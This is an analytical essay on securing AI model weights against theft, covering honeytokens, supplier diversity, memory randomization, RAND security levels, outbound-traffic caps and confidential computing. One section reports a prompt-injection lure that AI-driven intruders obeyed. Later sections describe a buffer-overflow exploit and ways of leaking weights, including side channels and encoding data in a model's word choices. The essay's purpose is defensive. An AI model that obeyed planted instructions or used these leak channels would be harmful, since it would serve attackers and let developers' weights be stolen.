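According to UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sought evidence from ordinary organizations on whether decoys reveal intruders already inside, whether they keep revealing new ones, and whether attackers change their behavior when they know decoys are in use nationally.

The NCSC published its first findings in December 2025. The work involved 121 organizations, 14 companies that sell deception products, and 10 product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment, according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics*. Most organizations thought decoys could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack and learning about attackers. The NCSC also found that decoys can help defenders see what is happening in old or unusual systems.

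These findings are mostly judgments by the participants. The NCSC noted a lack of outcome-based metrics, such as the share of intruders that decoys caught or the time they saved. The trials are therefore evidence that decoys are usable and that organizations like them, but the trials can't replace Tularosa as a measure of how well decoys work.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, badly configured decoys may miss threats, create a false sense of security or give attackers a way in. Networks also change, so somebody has to keep adjusting the decoys. If a honeytoken still sends its alerts to an engineer who has left, the remaining staff can't tell from the lack of alerts whether an intruder has touched it.

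Even when decoys work, a lack of alerts justifies only limited confidence that no intruder is inside. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one is. If its decoys would have caught 60 percent of intruders by now, the lack of alerts lowers that chance to about 4 percent. If they would have caught only 10 percent, the chance falls only to about 9 percent. The company can at least rule out broken tokens by triggering them from time to time.

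Ninety percent of the organizations preferred not to advertise their decoys. The NCSC pointed to evidence that attackers become less confident when they believe a target uses deception, which fits the Tularosa results. A developer could reasonably announce that it has decoys but keep their locations and the product's name secret, because technical details helped the red team on its fourth visit.

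The NCSC's longer-term plan includes 200,000 simple decoys in cloud environments and two million honeytokens. If the agency eventually publishes how many of them real intruders touched, the evidence on how well decoys work will be much better.

### An alert at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had thousands of honeytokens in its code and infrastructure. One of them triggered an alert on April 26, 2025, according to *Grafana security update* (2025). The security team traced the alert to a recently enabled GitHub Action, an automated process that runs when someone proposes a change to the code. A configuration mistake had let an outsider obtain a limited number of real access tokens, which the team canceled.

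The investigation ended on May 12. Grafana Labs found no changes to its code, no access to production systems and no exposure of customer data. In an August article, *Canary tokens* (2025), it credited the honeytokens with revealing the attacker's trail.

This case fits the basic argument for honeytokens well. The company had made an ordinary configuration mistake, and the intruder collected credentials, one of which was fake. The company also had people who could respond on a Saturday. We don't know what would have happened without the alert, and companies are more likely to write about tokens that worked than about ones intruders avoided.

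A year later, a cybercrime group got into the company's code repositories, downloaded its codebase and demanded a ransom, as Grafana Labs (2026) confirmed. Any alerts the company's honeytokens raised this time did not prevent the download. The second case is more worrying for model weights because the intruders left with the files.

### AI-driven intruders

There is much less evidence on whether AI-driven attackers fall for decoys. The security company Sysdig investigated attacks on a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, and planted a file in a vulnerable system. The file instructed any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told Infosecurity Magazine that every AI-driven operator the company tracked repeated the marker. A human attacker opened the same file twice, recognized it as bait and moved on.

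Morin did not say in her comments how many operators there were, and Sysdig sells security products. If the company used the marker to decide which attackers were AI-driven, the perfect score would also be circular. The trick tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a file, not whether it can recognize a fake password. Developers are trying to make models ignore such instructions, so the trick may not work for long.

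An AI agent might still trigger more honeytokens than a person, because it can try another password with almost no effort. But an attacker could tell the agent to avoid anything suspicious, and the agent would keep following that rule where a person might get impatient.

Attackers' speed is a more certain problem. The article *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* quotes Anthropic's account of a 2025 campaign in which AI did most of the work, faster than human hackers could. It also cites the research firm Gartner, which recommends defenses that act without waiting for people. A honeytoken alert that gives defenders an hour to respond to a human team may give them only a few minutes against software, so automatic responses matter more.

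### Exploration and targeted theft

How often a honeytoken catches someone depends heavily on how much that person needs to explore. Suppose an intruder finds 200 credentials, 10 of which are fake, and tries some of them at random. The chance of hitting at least one fake is

P(alert) = 1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × …)

with one fraction for each credential tried. The table also shows the result if 20 of the 200 are fake.

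| Credentials tried | 10 fakes | 20 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 41% | 66% |
| 20 | 66% | 89% |
| 40 | 90% | 99% |

With 10 fake credentials in place, an intruder who tries 20 credentials has about a 66 percent chance of setting off an alert, while one who tries two has about a 10 percent chance. Decoys are therefore much better at catching exploration than targeted theft. Doubling the number of fakes to 20 helps, but an intruder who tries two credentials still has an 81 percent chance of avoiding them.

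Skilled intruders don't choose at random. If an intruder can recognize and skip eight of the ten fakes, the chance of an alert after 20 attempts falls from 66 to about 20 percent. The chance rises if the fakes look more useful than the real credentials, as the Windows XP decoys apparently did.

The alert also has to come before the intruder finds what they want. Suppose the intruder tries credentials in random order and stops at the first one that reaches the weights. The other real credentials don't affect which comes first, so

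P(alert comes first) = fakes / (fakes + credentials that reach the weights)

If an intruder picks at random from 10 fake credentials (honeytokens) and 40 real ones that reach the weights, the chance of picking a fake is 20 percent. Tripling the fakes to 30 raises it to 43 percent. Keeping 10 fakes but cutting the real credentials to five raises it to 67 percent. Removing unnecessary access, which is basic hygiene, can therefore do more to make honeytokens useful than adding more of them.

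### Decoys for model weights

An AI developer could place decoys at several points along the way to the weights.

| Decoy | Where it could sit | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Fake storage key | Configuration files, code repositories, systems that build and test code | It stays the same while the real keys change |
| Fake service account | The company's list of accounts | It has no history of logins |
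| Fake storage path | Job scripts, internal documentation | No training job ever reads or writes there |
| Fake weight file | A neglected server, or storage near the real weights | Its size, date or format doesn't match the real ones |

The normal activity around a real system is hard to fake. TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* describes products that generate artificial user behavior and network traffic to make decoys more believable. Decoy weights would need a fake training run that saves a new version every few hours, and test programs that appear to load it. This takes a lot of work and storage, which a fake key in a configuration file doesn't require.

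A fake weight file only has to look real until someone reads it. A thief could copy the first few megabytes and notice that the numbers don't resemble a trained model, but reading them would already have set off the alert. More realism is useful if the developer wants the thief to waste time or leave with the wrong file. The developer could then use a publicly available model under a false name, so that the thief gets nothing valuable.

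Researchers can trigger these decoys too. A script that measures storage use may open every weight file it finds, and an evaluation program may automatically load the newest one. The security team could exempt such programs from alerts, but an intruder who took over an exempt program's account could then read the decoy unnoticed. Putting the decoy where these programs don't run is safer.

The developer also has to decide who should know which files are decoys. Researchers who know cause fewer false alarms, but a dishonest one can avoid the decoys or sell the list. It seems sensible to tell everyone that decoys exist but only a few people where they are.

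### Thieves who don't need to explore

An informed insider may never touch a decoy. A researcher who works with the weights every day knows the real path and has a valid login, so they don't need to try unfamiliar credentials, and adding more decoys wouldn't change that. Decoys are more likely to catch an insider who looks beyond their own project, or someone who took the job under a false identity and still has to find out where everything is.

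Outsiders can obtain the same knowledge. An intruder who has read months of internal messages may know what the real storage is called before going near it. A tampered programming library requires even less knowledge, because it may run inside the program that loads the weights, where it can copy them with that program's permissions.

Hardware-level attacks avoid decoys for a similar reason. To run a model, a developer must load its weights into the memory of AI chips. An attacker who has modified a server before delivery, or taken control of the software built into its components, could try to read the weights from that memory. No one runs the fake model, so the memory contains only real weights.

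## What do diversity and randomization buy, and what do they cost?

Decoys don't hinder a thief who already knows where the weights are. Diversity and randomization might, because they interfere with the thief's tools and knowledge even if nobody raises an alarm. But "diversity" can mean either of two opposite arrangements, one of which makes weights easier to steal.

### Products in series and in parallel

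Suppose a company uses two security products, and an intruder has a 10 percent chance of defeating each. In series, one product stands behind the other, so the intruder has to defeat both. In parallel, each product guards its own route to the weights, so defeating either one is enough. If the two chances are independent:

P(theft in series) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

P(theft in parallel) = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

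If the company bought the same product twice, the risk would be about 10 percent in both arrangements, because a flaw that defeats one copy also defeats the other. Using a second supplier therefore cuts the risk to a tenth of that level in series but nearly doubles it in parallel.

Real products are rarely independent. Their makers may use the same chip or programming library, or the same engineer may misconfigure both. Suppose a fifth of the 10 percent comes from such shared flaws. The intruder then has a 2 percent chance of defeating both products with one flaw, and an 8 percent chance of defeating each product with a flaw of its own:

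P(theft in series) ≈ 2% + (8% × 8%) ≈ 2.6%

| Arrangement | Same product twice | Two products, no shared flaws | Two products, some shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 10% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Parallel | 10% | 19% | 17% |

Adding a third product in series, with the same shared flaws, would lower the risk only from 2.6 to about 2.1 percent. If half of the 10 percent came from shared flaws, two products would still leave a risk of just over 5 percent. A company that already has two suppliers will usually gain more from finding out what they have in common than from adding a third.

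Engineers often choose the parallel arrangement, with good reason, to keep a service running. If two data centers each have a 10 percent chance of failing independently, both fail only 1 percent of the time. But having two data centers also gives a thief two places to look for the weights. Advice about diversity that is meant to prevent outages can therefore be exactly wrong for preventing theft.

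### Several clouds and kinds of chip

A developer might keep its weights with three cloud providers because none of them has enough AI chips. If a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding at each provider, the chance of at least one theft is 27 percent. Adding a provider that is less secure than the existing one raises the risk proportionally more. For example, adding a provider with a 10 percent risk to one with a 2 percent risk raises the total to about 12 percent, most of it from the new provider.

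A developer that runs the same model on two kinds of AI chip also lets a thief choose the one with weaker protection. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips differ in how well they protect weights in memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial threat models don't cover physical attacks.

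Using several kinds of chip has one security benefit. If someone discovers a serious flaw in one kind, the developer can move its models to another while it waits for a fix. This helps only if the developer learns of the flaw before a thief uses it.

A developer can also arrange two clouds in series by storing encrypted weights with one provider and the decryption key with the other, so that a thief has to break into both. The protection ends when the developer loads the weights to run the model, because the chip has to compute with the unencrypted numbers. Separating the weights from the key therefore suits backups and retired models better than models in daily use.

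### Two encryptors on one link

The draft SL5 standard uses diversity in series. NIST's heterogeneity control lets each organization choose which components to vary, and Thiergart and colleagues name only one kind, the paired network encryptors on links between facilities. They base the pairing on the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two".

Data leaving a facility goes through the inner encryptor and then through the outer one, which encrypts it again. Someone who taps the cable and defeats the outer device still gets only the inner device's encrypted output. This protects against flaws in one supplier's firmware, hardware design, key management or handling of network protocols. It doesn't protect against an intruder inside the facility, who can read the data before it reaches either device.

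Two manufacturers could still buy the same chip or software library from a third company. Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues tell organizations to investigate their suppliers' own suppliers, which could reveal such overlaps. They also leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link against a state. If the encryptors can't, developers would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives.

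NIST's heterogeneity control includes a warning about the drawbacks of diversity, which Ross and Pillitteri repeat in their own requirement. They write that diversity can add complexity and management work that may lead to "mistakes and unauthorized configurations". According to CSF Tools' *SC-29*, the control is in none of NIST's baselines, not even the one for high-impact systems.

We can use the calculation above to judge how serious this warning is. With a 2 percent risk from shared flaws, each encryptor's own risk would have to rise from 8 to about 28 percent before two encryptors became worse than one. An increase that large seems unlikely for a few single-purpose devices. When systems run in parallel, the risk is already higher than with one, and any extra mistakes add to it. If running two clouds raised the risk at each from 10 to 15 percent, the total would be 28 percent.

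### The monoculture debate

Security experts have argued about diversity since at least 2003, when *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) called the dominance of Microsoft's software a danger to society. Windows made up 94 percent of the client software sold to American consumers in 2002. The paper called this uniformity a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. Worms such as Slammer, which copy themselves from one computer to the next, could spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Having extra computers helped against such a worm only if they were of a different kind.

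The best-known argument for diversity concerns attacks that cascade across millions of machines. It treats attacks on unique and valuable targets, such as military computers, as a separate problem, because a society can identify those targets and concentrate its defenses around them. Model weights clearly belong with the unique targets, so the argument is no reason to spread them across several platforms.

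Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, argued that common products suffer more infections because attackers prefer to target them and because infections spread faster among them. The first reason hardly applies to weights, since a state that wants a particular model will attack whatever software its developer uses. The second applies inside the developer's network, where an intruder with one working exploit can use it on every identical server.

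Bradner (2004) calculated that an organization with operating systems from ten vendors would have only about 10 percent of its machines at risk from any one flaw, though it "might be an important 10%". That qualification matters more than the 10 percent figure when protecting weights, because a thief needs only one machine that can read them. Bradner also doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable operating systems. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two systems has to watch for flaws in both.

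Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later raised three objections to its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010). First, he wrote that computers with the same operating system still differ in their configurations, firewalls and updates, so even the virulent Storm worm infected only one to ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires more expertise, and he thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two run by less expert staff. Third, he argued that two varieties are little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its components.

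Schneier's last objection holds for products in parallel but not for products in series, where an intruder has to defeat both rather than just the weaker one.

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University made the debate more precise by asking which attacks diversity stops. The US Air Force planned to give all its new desktop computers almost identical software and requested a workshop on the risks, held in October 2007. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), divides attacks into three classes.

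| Attack | What the intruder exploits | Identical computers | Different computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the machine | Safer, because experts can perfect one setup | Riskier, because at least one setup is probably wrong |
| Technology | A flaw in the software itself | Riskier, because one exploit works everywhere | Safer, because it works on only some machines |
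| Trust | Machines that trust their neighbors too much | Still at risk | Riskier, because any weak machine is a way to reach the others |

Birman and Schneider recommended that the Air Force go ahead with the identical setup, add diversity automatically through software, and reduce trust between machines on the same network segment. In a later article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they again concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defense.

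The warning about trust applies directly to a weight enclave, because its machines have to work closely together. Filling the enclave with different kinds of servers would give an intruder more ways in, and one compromised server might be enough to reach the weights. The remedy proposed alongside that warning was least privilege, which is basic hygiene.

The workshop is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The participants did not study servers, where weights are stored, and they had no data on how common each class of attack was. But they expected a state to save subtle attacks for targets where obvious ones fail. If they were right, technology attacks become more common once a developer has fixed its configurations, which makes automated diversity more valuable.

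### Address-space randomization

The most widespread form of automated diversity is address-space randomization, which places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in a computer's memory. It interferes with a common kind of attack that works like this:

1. A program reserves a fixed amount of memory, say 64 bytes, for a message from outside, but doesn't check how long the message is.
2. The attacker sends a longer message. The excess overwrites nearby memory, including the return address, which determines where the program continues after this task.
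3. The attacker replaces the return address with the address of a function that runs commands. Without randomization, identical computers have this function at the same address, so one exploit works on all of them.
4. With randomization, the operating system shifts whole blocks of memory by a random distance when the program starts. The attacker's address now points to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes.

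An attacker can still guess the memory layout. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server running on a 32-bit version of Linux with this protection. The block they needed could be in any of 65,536 positions (16 random bits). After each crash, the server started a new process with the same layout, so they could try the positions one by one. A wrong guess closed the connection, while the right one made it hang for 16 seconds. On average, they gained control of the server after 216 seconds.

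Changing the layout after every guess only doubles the attacker's average work. With a fixed layout, each wrong guess rules out one position, so the attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If the layout changes every time, wrong guesses rule out nothing, and the average rises to 65,536. Adding one random bit to a fixed layout has the same effect. The table extends this result to more random bits, assuming the attacker guesses at the same speed.

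| Random bits | Average time with a fixed layout | Average time with a new layout after each guess |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 24 | 15 hours | 31 hours |
| 32 | 164 days | 328 days |
| 40 | 115 years | 230 years |

Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers, which have room for many more random bits, to be the most promising remedy. These are now standard, so the 216-second result no longer describes a typical server, but the factor of two doesn't depend on the kind of computer.

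More random bits don't help if the attacker can learn an address instead of guessing it. The tested protection shifts each block as a whole, so one leaked address reveals the position of everything else in that block. An attacker may then need two flaws, one to leak an address and another to take control, which is again a series arrangement. Google's finding that phone exploits increasingly combine three or more flaws fits this pattern, though the increase reflects many kinds of hardening.

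Randomization causes some attacks to crash the server instead of stealing the weights. The workshop report treats crashes as a serious drawback because the Air Force needs its computers to keep running in combat. An AI developer should readily accept them, since a crashed server is a nuisance but the theft of weights can't be undone. Shacham and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for a defender who notices an attacker's guesses. Shutting down the server interrupts the service, while leaving it on gives the attacker more tries. Shutting down is the better choice for a server that holds weights, and software would have to do it because a person would rarely react within four minutes.

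*N-Variant Systems* proposes a form of automated diversity that does not depend on secrets. A computer runs two or more variants of a program whose weaknesses don't overlap, so an input that exploits one variant should make another behave differently, and the difference reveals the attack. According to the paper, this can block large classes of attacks, including those that rely on fixed memory addresses. The drawback is that the computer does the same work at least twice. That would add a great deal of computation for a large AI model, but probably an acceptable amount for a small program that checks what leaves the enclave.

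### Moving target defense

Moving target defense applies the same idea to a whole network. In the version Ross and Pillitteri describe, an organization changes where it processes or stores data, on a schedule or at random times. They expect an intruder who has to search again to lose time and to be more likely to make a mistake that reveals the intrusion.

Changing server addresses could help against thieves whom decoys miss, such as someone who has learned a server's address from stolen messages. If that address is out of date, the thief has to search for the new one, and a decoy may catch them.

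When a server's address changes, legitimate programs still have to find it, so the network needs a directory of current addresses. An intruder who controls a researcher's account can often use that directory too. Changing addresses therefore works best against outsiders with old information, and does little against insiders or intruders who already control an account that can read the weights.

Moving more often doesn't solve this problem, for the same reason that changing a memory layout after every guess doesn't. Suppose a server could be at any of 1,000 addresses, and each address an intruder tries has a 0.1 percent chance of raising an alarm. If the server stays put, the intruder finds it without raising an alarm about 63 percent of the time. If it moves after every attempt, the figure drops to 50 percent. Leaving the server in place and doubling the chance of an alarm to 0.2 percent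 would help more, lowering the figure to about 43 percent.

Moving the weights is a worse idea than moving the servers' addresses. Every move creates a new copy, and someone has to delete the old one. If one deletion in a hundred fails and the company moves its weights every week, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one undeleted copy after a year. Ross and Pillitteri mention replication as one technique for moving storage, but replicating weights would add the stray copies that an inventory is supposed to eliminate.

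They also suggest randomizing people's routines, for instance by doing tasks at different times of day or rotating staff between roles. Searching for stray copies on a random day each week takes no more effort than searching every Monday, and a dishonest employee can't plan around it. Rotating security engineers takes more effort, because each has to learn a new system.

### Who does the extra work?

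The cost of diversity depends mostly on whether a supplier provides the variety or the developer's own staff have to maintain it.

| Form | Who provides the variety | What the developer's staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Address-space randomization | The maker of the operating system | Leave it switched on and accept harder debugging |
| New internal addresses | Network software | Make sure programs can find each other after a change |
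| Several virtual operating systems | Virtualization software | Test and update every version |
| Two encryptors in series | Two manufacturers | Learn both products and install two sets of updates |
| A second cloud or kind of chip | The developer itself | Maintain a second set of permissions, logs and security rules |

Address-space randomization is the measure most clearly worth using, because the operating system creates a different layout without anyone having to design or maintain one. Shacham and colleagues note that randomized programs are harder to debug and support. Since an engineer in a hurry may be tempted to switch randomization off for that reason, the security team should check that it is on.

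Virtual machines are a cheaper way to vary operating systems than buying different computers. Ross and Pillitteri write that changing virtual systems takes less configuration work than changing real ones, but that frequent changes can still be difficult to manage. Staff also have to patch each version. All the versions depend on the software that runs the virtual machines, so a flaw in that software would count as a shared flaw in the earlier calculation. The BRICKSTORM intruders copied whole virtual machines from outside, so the operating system inside would have made no difference.

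Putting two products in series costs moderately more than using one. The Art of Service gives the example of running one vendor's virtual private network (an encrypted connection) inside another's. Like the encryptors in the SL5 draft, this needs a few people who know both products well, but not a second security team if the developer limits the pairing to a small number of important links.

A second cloud comes close to needing a second security team. Each provider has its own system of permissions, and a mistake in either could expose the weights. Schneier pointed out running two systems doesn't take twice the expertise, because some skills carry over. But if a team of 24 divides its time evenly between two clouds, each gets the equivalent of 12 people, and a thief can choose which one to attack.

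A developer that needs a second cloud for computing power can avoid much of this problem by keeping its most valuable weights on the first. It can use the second for experiments with smaller models, whose theft would matter less.

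## What do limits on copies and outbound traffic add?

Keeping the most valuable weights on one cloud leaves a thief fewer places to steal them from. A developer can also limit how many copies exist, who can read them, and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Setting these limits takes engineers' time that could go to patching or decoys, but a cap on outbound traffic should still work after both of those have failed.

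### Eight urgent priorities

RAND (2024) named eight measures that frontier developers should treat as urgent. It thought most of them were feasible within about a year and found that developers had not yet implemented them comprehensively. The table compares the measures with public signs of progress, most of which come from the developers' own accounts.

| Priority in 2024 | Public signs of progress by autumn 2026 |
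|---|---|
| A security plan built around weight theft | Anthropic says which attackers its protections should stop and which they exclude |
| All copies on a few monitored systems | Anthropic publishes no count, and in May 2025 the co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said weights were sometimes still on laptops |
| Fewer people with access | Anthropic and OpenAI both cut standing access in 2026 |
| Interfaces that make weights hard to copy | OpenAI announced stronger protection for GPT-6 Astra's weights without explaining how it works |
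| Insider-threat programs | Anthropic requires a second person's approval, but doesn't claim to stop the insiders closest to the weights |
| Several layers of defense | OpenAI added barriers between its research systems |
| Skilled outside teams that attack the system | Professional testers attack Anthropic's systems, but the company doesn't publish detailed results |
| Confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip uses them | Commercial chips still had gaps in March 2026 |

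Developers have acted on some of this advice, but they might have done so without RAND. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023, before RAND's final report came out, that it shared unreleased weights only with Microsoft. RAND's influence is clearer in the vocabulary developers use, though using its scale of security levels is much easier than reaching the upper ones. Google DeepMind uses the levels in its safety framework, and Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributing to the SL5 draft.

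None of the eight priorities involves decoys or a second supplier. In RAND's five levels, decoys first appear at SL3, where most employees should neither know about them nor be able to look them up. At SL4, decoys should be high-quality and heavily monitored, and there should be other monitoring systems that most employees can't see. SL5 adds no new kind of decoy. Randomization appears only in narrow forms, such as secret text placed before users' prompts at SL2 and small random changes to the model's outputs at SL4. RAND considers such AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

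### The arithmetic of an egress limit

The time a thief needs to send out the weights is the file size divided by the connection speed. Two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, take about 4.4 hours to send at one gigabit per second and about 185 days at one megabit per second.

However, the thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which shrinks a model with 16-bit weights to a quarter of its size. Many large models also consist of parts called experts, and only some of them process any given token. RAND therefore warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

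| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The weights rounded to four bits | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |

RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are at most a tenth of their size in memory. Better compression could shrink them further, since a thief will accept a copy that works slightly worse. But the thief has to run the compression on the developer's machines, which takes computing time and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

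A slow transfer also makes mediocre monitoring much more useful. Suppose the defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day. They would almost certainly miss a 4.4-hour transfer, but would notice a 46-day transfer about 61 percent of the time and a 185-day transfer about 98 percent of the time. These percentages are illustrative, and a patient thief may send data more slowly than the cap allows to blend in with normal traffic.

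### How low should the cap be?

RAND suggests a different cap for each of its upper security levels. The table shows how long a thief using the entire allowance would need to steal the weights.

| Level | What the cap covers | Suggested cap | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Systems where researchers run their own code on the weights | Under 1 percent of the weights' size per year | Over 100 years | Over 25 years |
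| SL4 | All continuous connections to the outside | For example, 5 percent per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| SL5 | Everything leaving the isolated network, including drives | 50 gigabytes per month | 3.3 years | 10 months |

The SL5 cap is the loosest for a model of this size because it is a fixed number of gigabytes. It equals the 5 percent cap only for a 12-terabyte model. But SL5 includes all the lower levels' requirements, so the stricter cap would still apply to network connections. RAND says that setting the SL4 threshold more accurately requires more research.

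The SL3 cap applies to a server where researchers can run any code but get back only a limited amount of output. RAND gives 400 kilobytes per hour as an example, or about 890 bits per second. That is roughly nine times RAND's estimate of how fast a person can read, so a researcher who only wants to read results would hardly notice the limit.

RAND also suggests giving each researcher a quota of one gigabyte per month. One account would need about 167 years to leak two terabytes. But an intruder who controls 50 accounts would need only 40 months, or ten months for the rounded weights. The company therefore has to limit the number of accounts as well as each account's output.

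At SL3, RAND accepts two alternatives to a cap. Researchers can work in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave, or they can use only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Such functions are difficult to design. For example, an engineer could obtain every weight by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight.

Some of RAND's experts thought output caps were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a cap that suits a research server might severely limit a public chatbot.

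### Anthropic's outbound controls

Anthropic has combined experimental limits on the rate of outbound traffic from its weight systems with a default block on outbound traffic from its computing clusters. The block restricts where data can go, but a thief may still be able to send the weights through an approved service, such as a cloud storage account. With only a rate limit, the thief could send the weights anywhere, but slowly. Using both makes sense, but outsiders who don't know Anthropic's rate can't tell whether it would delay a thief by hours or by months.

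### The SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on a bandwidth cap to prevent weights from leaving over the network. Their draft is for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so those models could run without an internet connection.

One proposal is a network that can span several buildings but has no external connections. Inside it, weight enclaves hold the systems that train, run and study the protected models. Each enclave must fit in a single facility and may run only tested and cryptographically signed code. AI-designed experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

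The hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", which a decoy can't do. They don't specify a number because the right limit depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output, an assumption that Thiergart and colleagues state. If a token takes up four bytes, an enclave with a cap of one megabit per second can send out about 31,000 tokens per second, which may be plenty for a research team. But a public service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out four terabytes, twice the size of the weights in this example. Any cap high enough for that service would be too high to keep the weights in for long.

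Developers can reduce how much output has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only summaries of results. The model could also write a brief plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

The draft's communications controls cover boundaries, encryption, separation and the pair of encryption devices from different suppliers, but they don't include decoys. This doesn't mean Thiergart and colleagues rejected decoys, since their first version covers only measures with long lead times. They plan to build later versions on existing government baselines. NIST's baselines leave out its decoy control, so decoys may not appear in those versions unless the task force adds them.

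### Approval by two people

An authorized employee may be able to copy the weights without triggering any outbound limit. RAND's SL3 therefore restricts how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 can run their own code with capped output, 50 can work with the weights directly in an isolated room, and 20 can make copies.

Suppose each person has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt or of losing their account to an intruder. The table shows the chance that a thief has enough people or accounts to act.

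| People with the permission | One person can act alone | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

Requiring two people helps much more when few people have the permission. It cuts the risk by a little more than half when 100 people have it, and by about nine-tenths when 20 do. The real benefit is probably smaller, because one phishing campaign can fool two colleagues.

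An intruder might also bypass the approval system. RAND warns about features that let engineers force a change through without review. At SL4, it recommends a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights, so that an intruder who controls several laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between the approvers, so that neither can act alone even if the approval software fails.

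### Confidential computing

A thief who can read a server's memory avoids decoys and most access controls. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area of the chip. RAND recommends that the encryption key be created in that area and never leave it, and that the area run only approved code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

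According to Thiergart and colleagues, approving each operation separately is not enough, because an intruder who controls the surrounding computer might combine harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as the research design Ascend-CC does. The developer could also merge operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks can't leak data, even in combination. Merging operations requires less help from chipmakers but may be more complicated for the developer.

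Confidential computing uses a protected chip to make the weights hard to read, and if an attacker defeats that protection, a bandwidth cap still slows the copying. A public service that produces too much output for a tight cap has to rely mainly on the protected chip.

### What can still get out?

A cap protects weights because they are large, so it does little for smaller secrets.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
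|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| A billion tokens of the model's answers | 4 gigabytes | 9 hours |
| A research idea in a few pages of code | 10 kilobytes | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | Less than a millisecond |

The encryption key may be the most dangerous item in the table, because a thief who has already stolen an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to read it. Very slow leaks matter because they can expose a key. RAND cites researchers who made isolated computers leak data through radio signals, a built-in speaker and memory modules. At 100 bits per second, a side channel like these would take about 5,000 years to leak two terabytes but less than three seconds to leak a 256-bit key. Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

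Drives bypass a network cap, and one that holds two terabytes fits in a pocket. At SL5, RAND wants any drive or disc that leaves the isolated network to hold at most a hundredth of the weights, or 20 gigabytes for two terabytes of weights. It exempts tamper-resistant devices that run the model without ever releasing the weights, though none existed when RAND wrote this.

Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, require encrypted drives when a transfer between enclaves exceeds the cap, so drives with complete copies of the weights may regularly travel between buildings. The cap then makes the network safer but makes security depend more on the couriers and on whoever holds the keys.

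An intruder who controls the software that runs a model could also hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and the intruder's program could use each choice to encode part of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for such hidden messages. A developer could also recompute a sample of answers on a separate machine and check that they match, but the developer would need to record the random numbers used to make each choice.

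An intruder can steal the weights faster by using more servers. Suppose each server holds one copy of the model and writes 2,000 tokens per second, or 64 kilobits. If the intruder could use all of that output, one server would need almost eight years to leak two terabytes, but 1,000 servers that each leak a different part would need about three days. Hiding the weights in plausible text takes longer, because only a fraction of each token can carry stolen data. Still, the cap on each server is a poor guide to the security of a large service unless the developer also limits total output.

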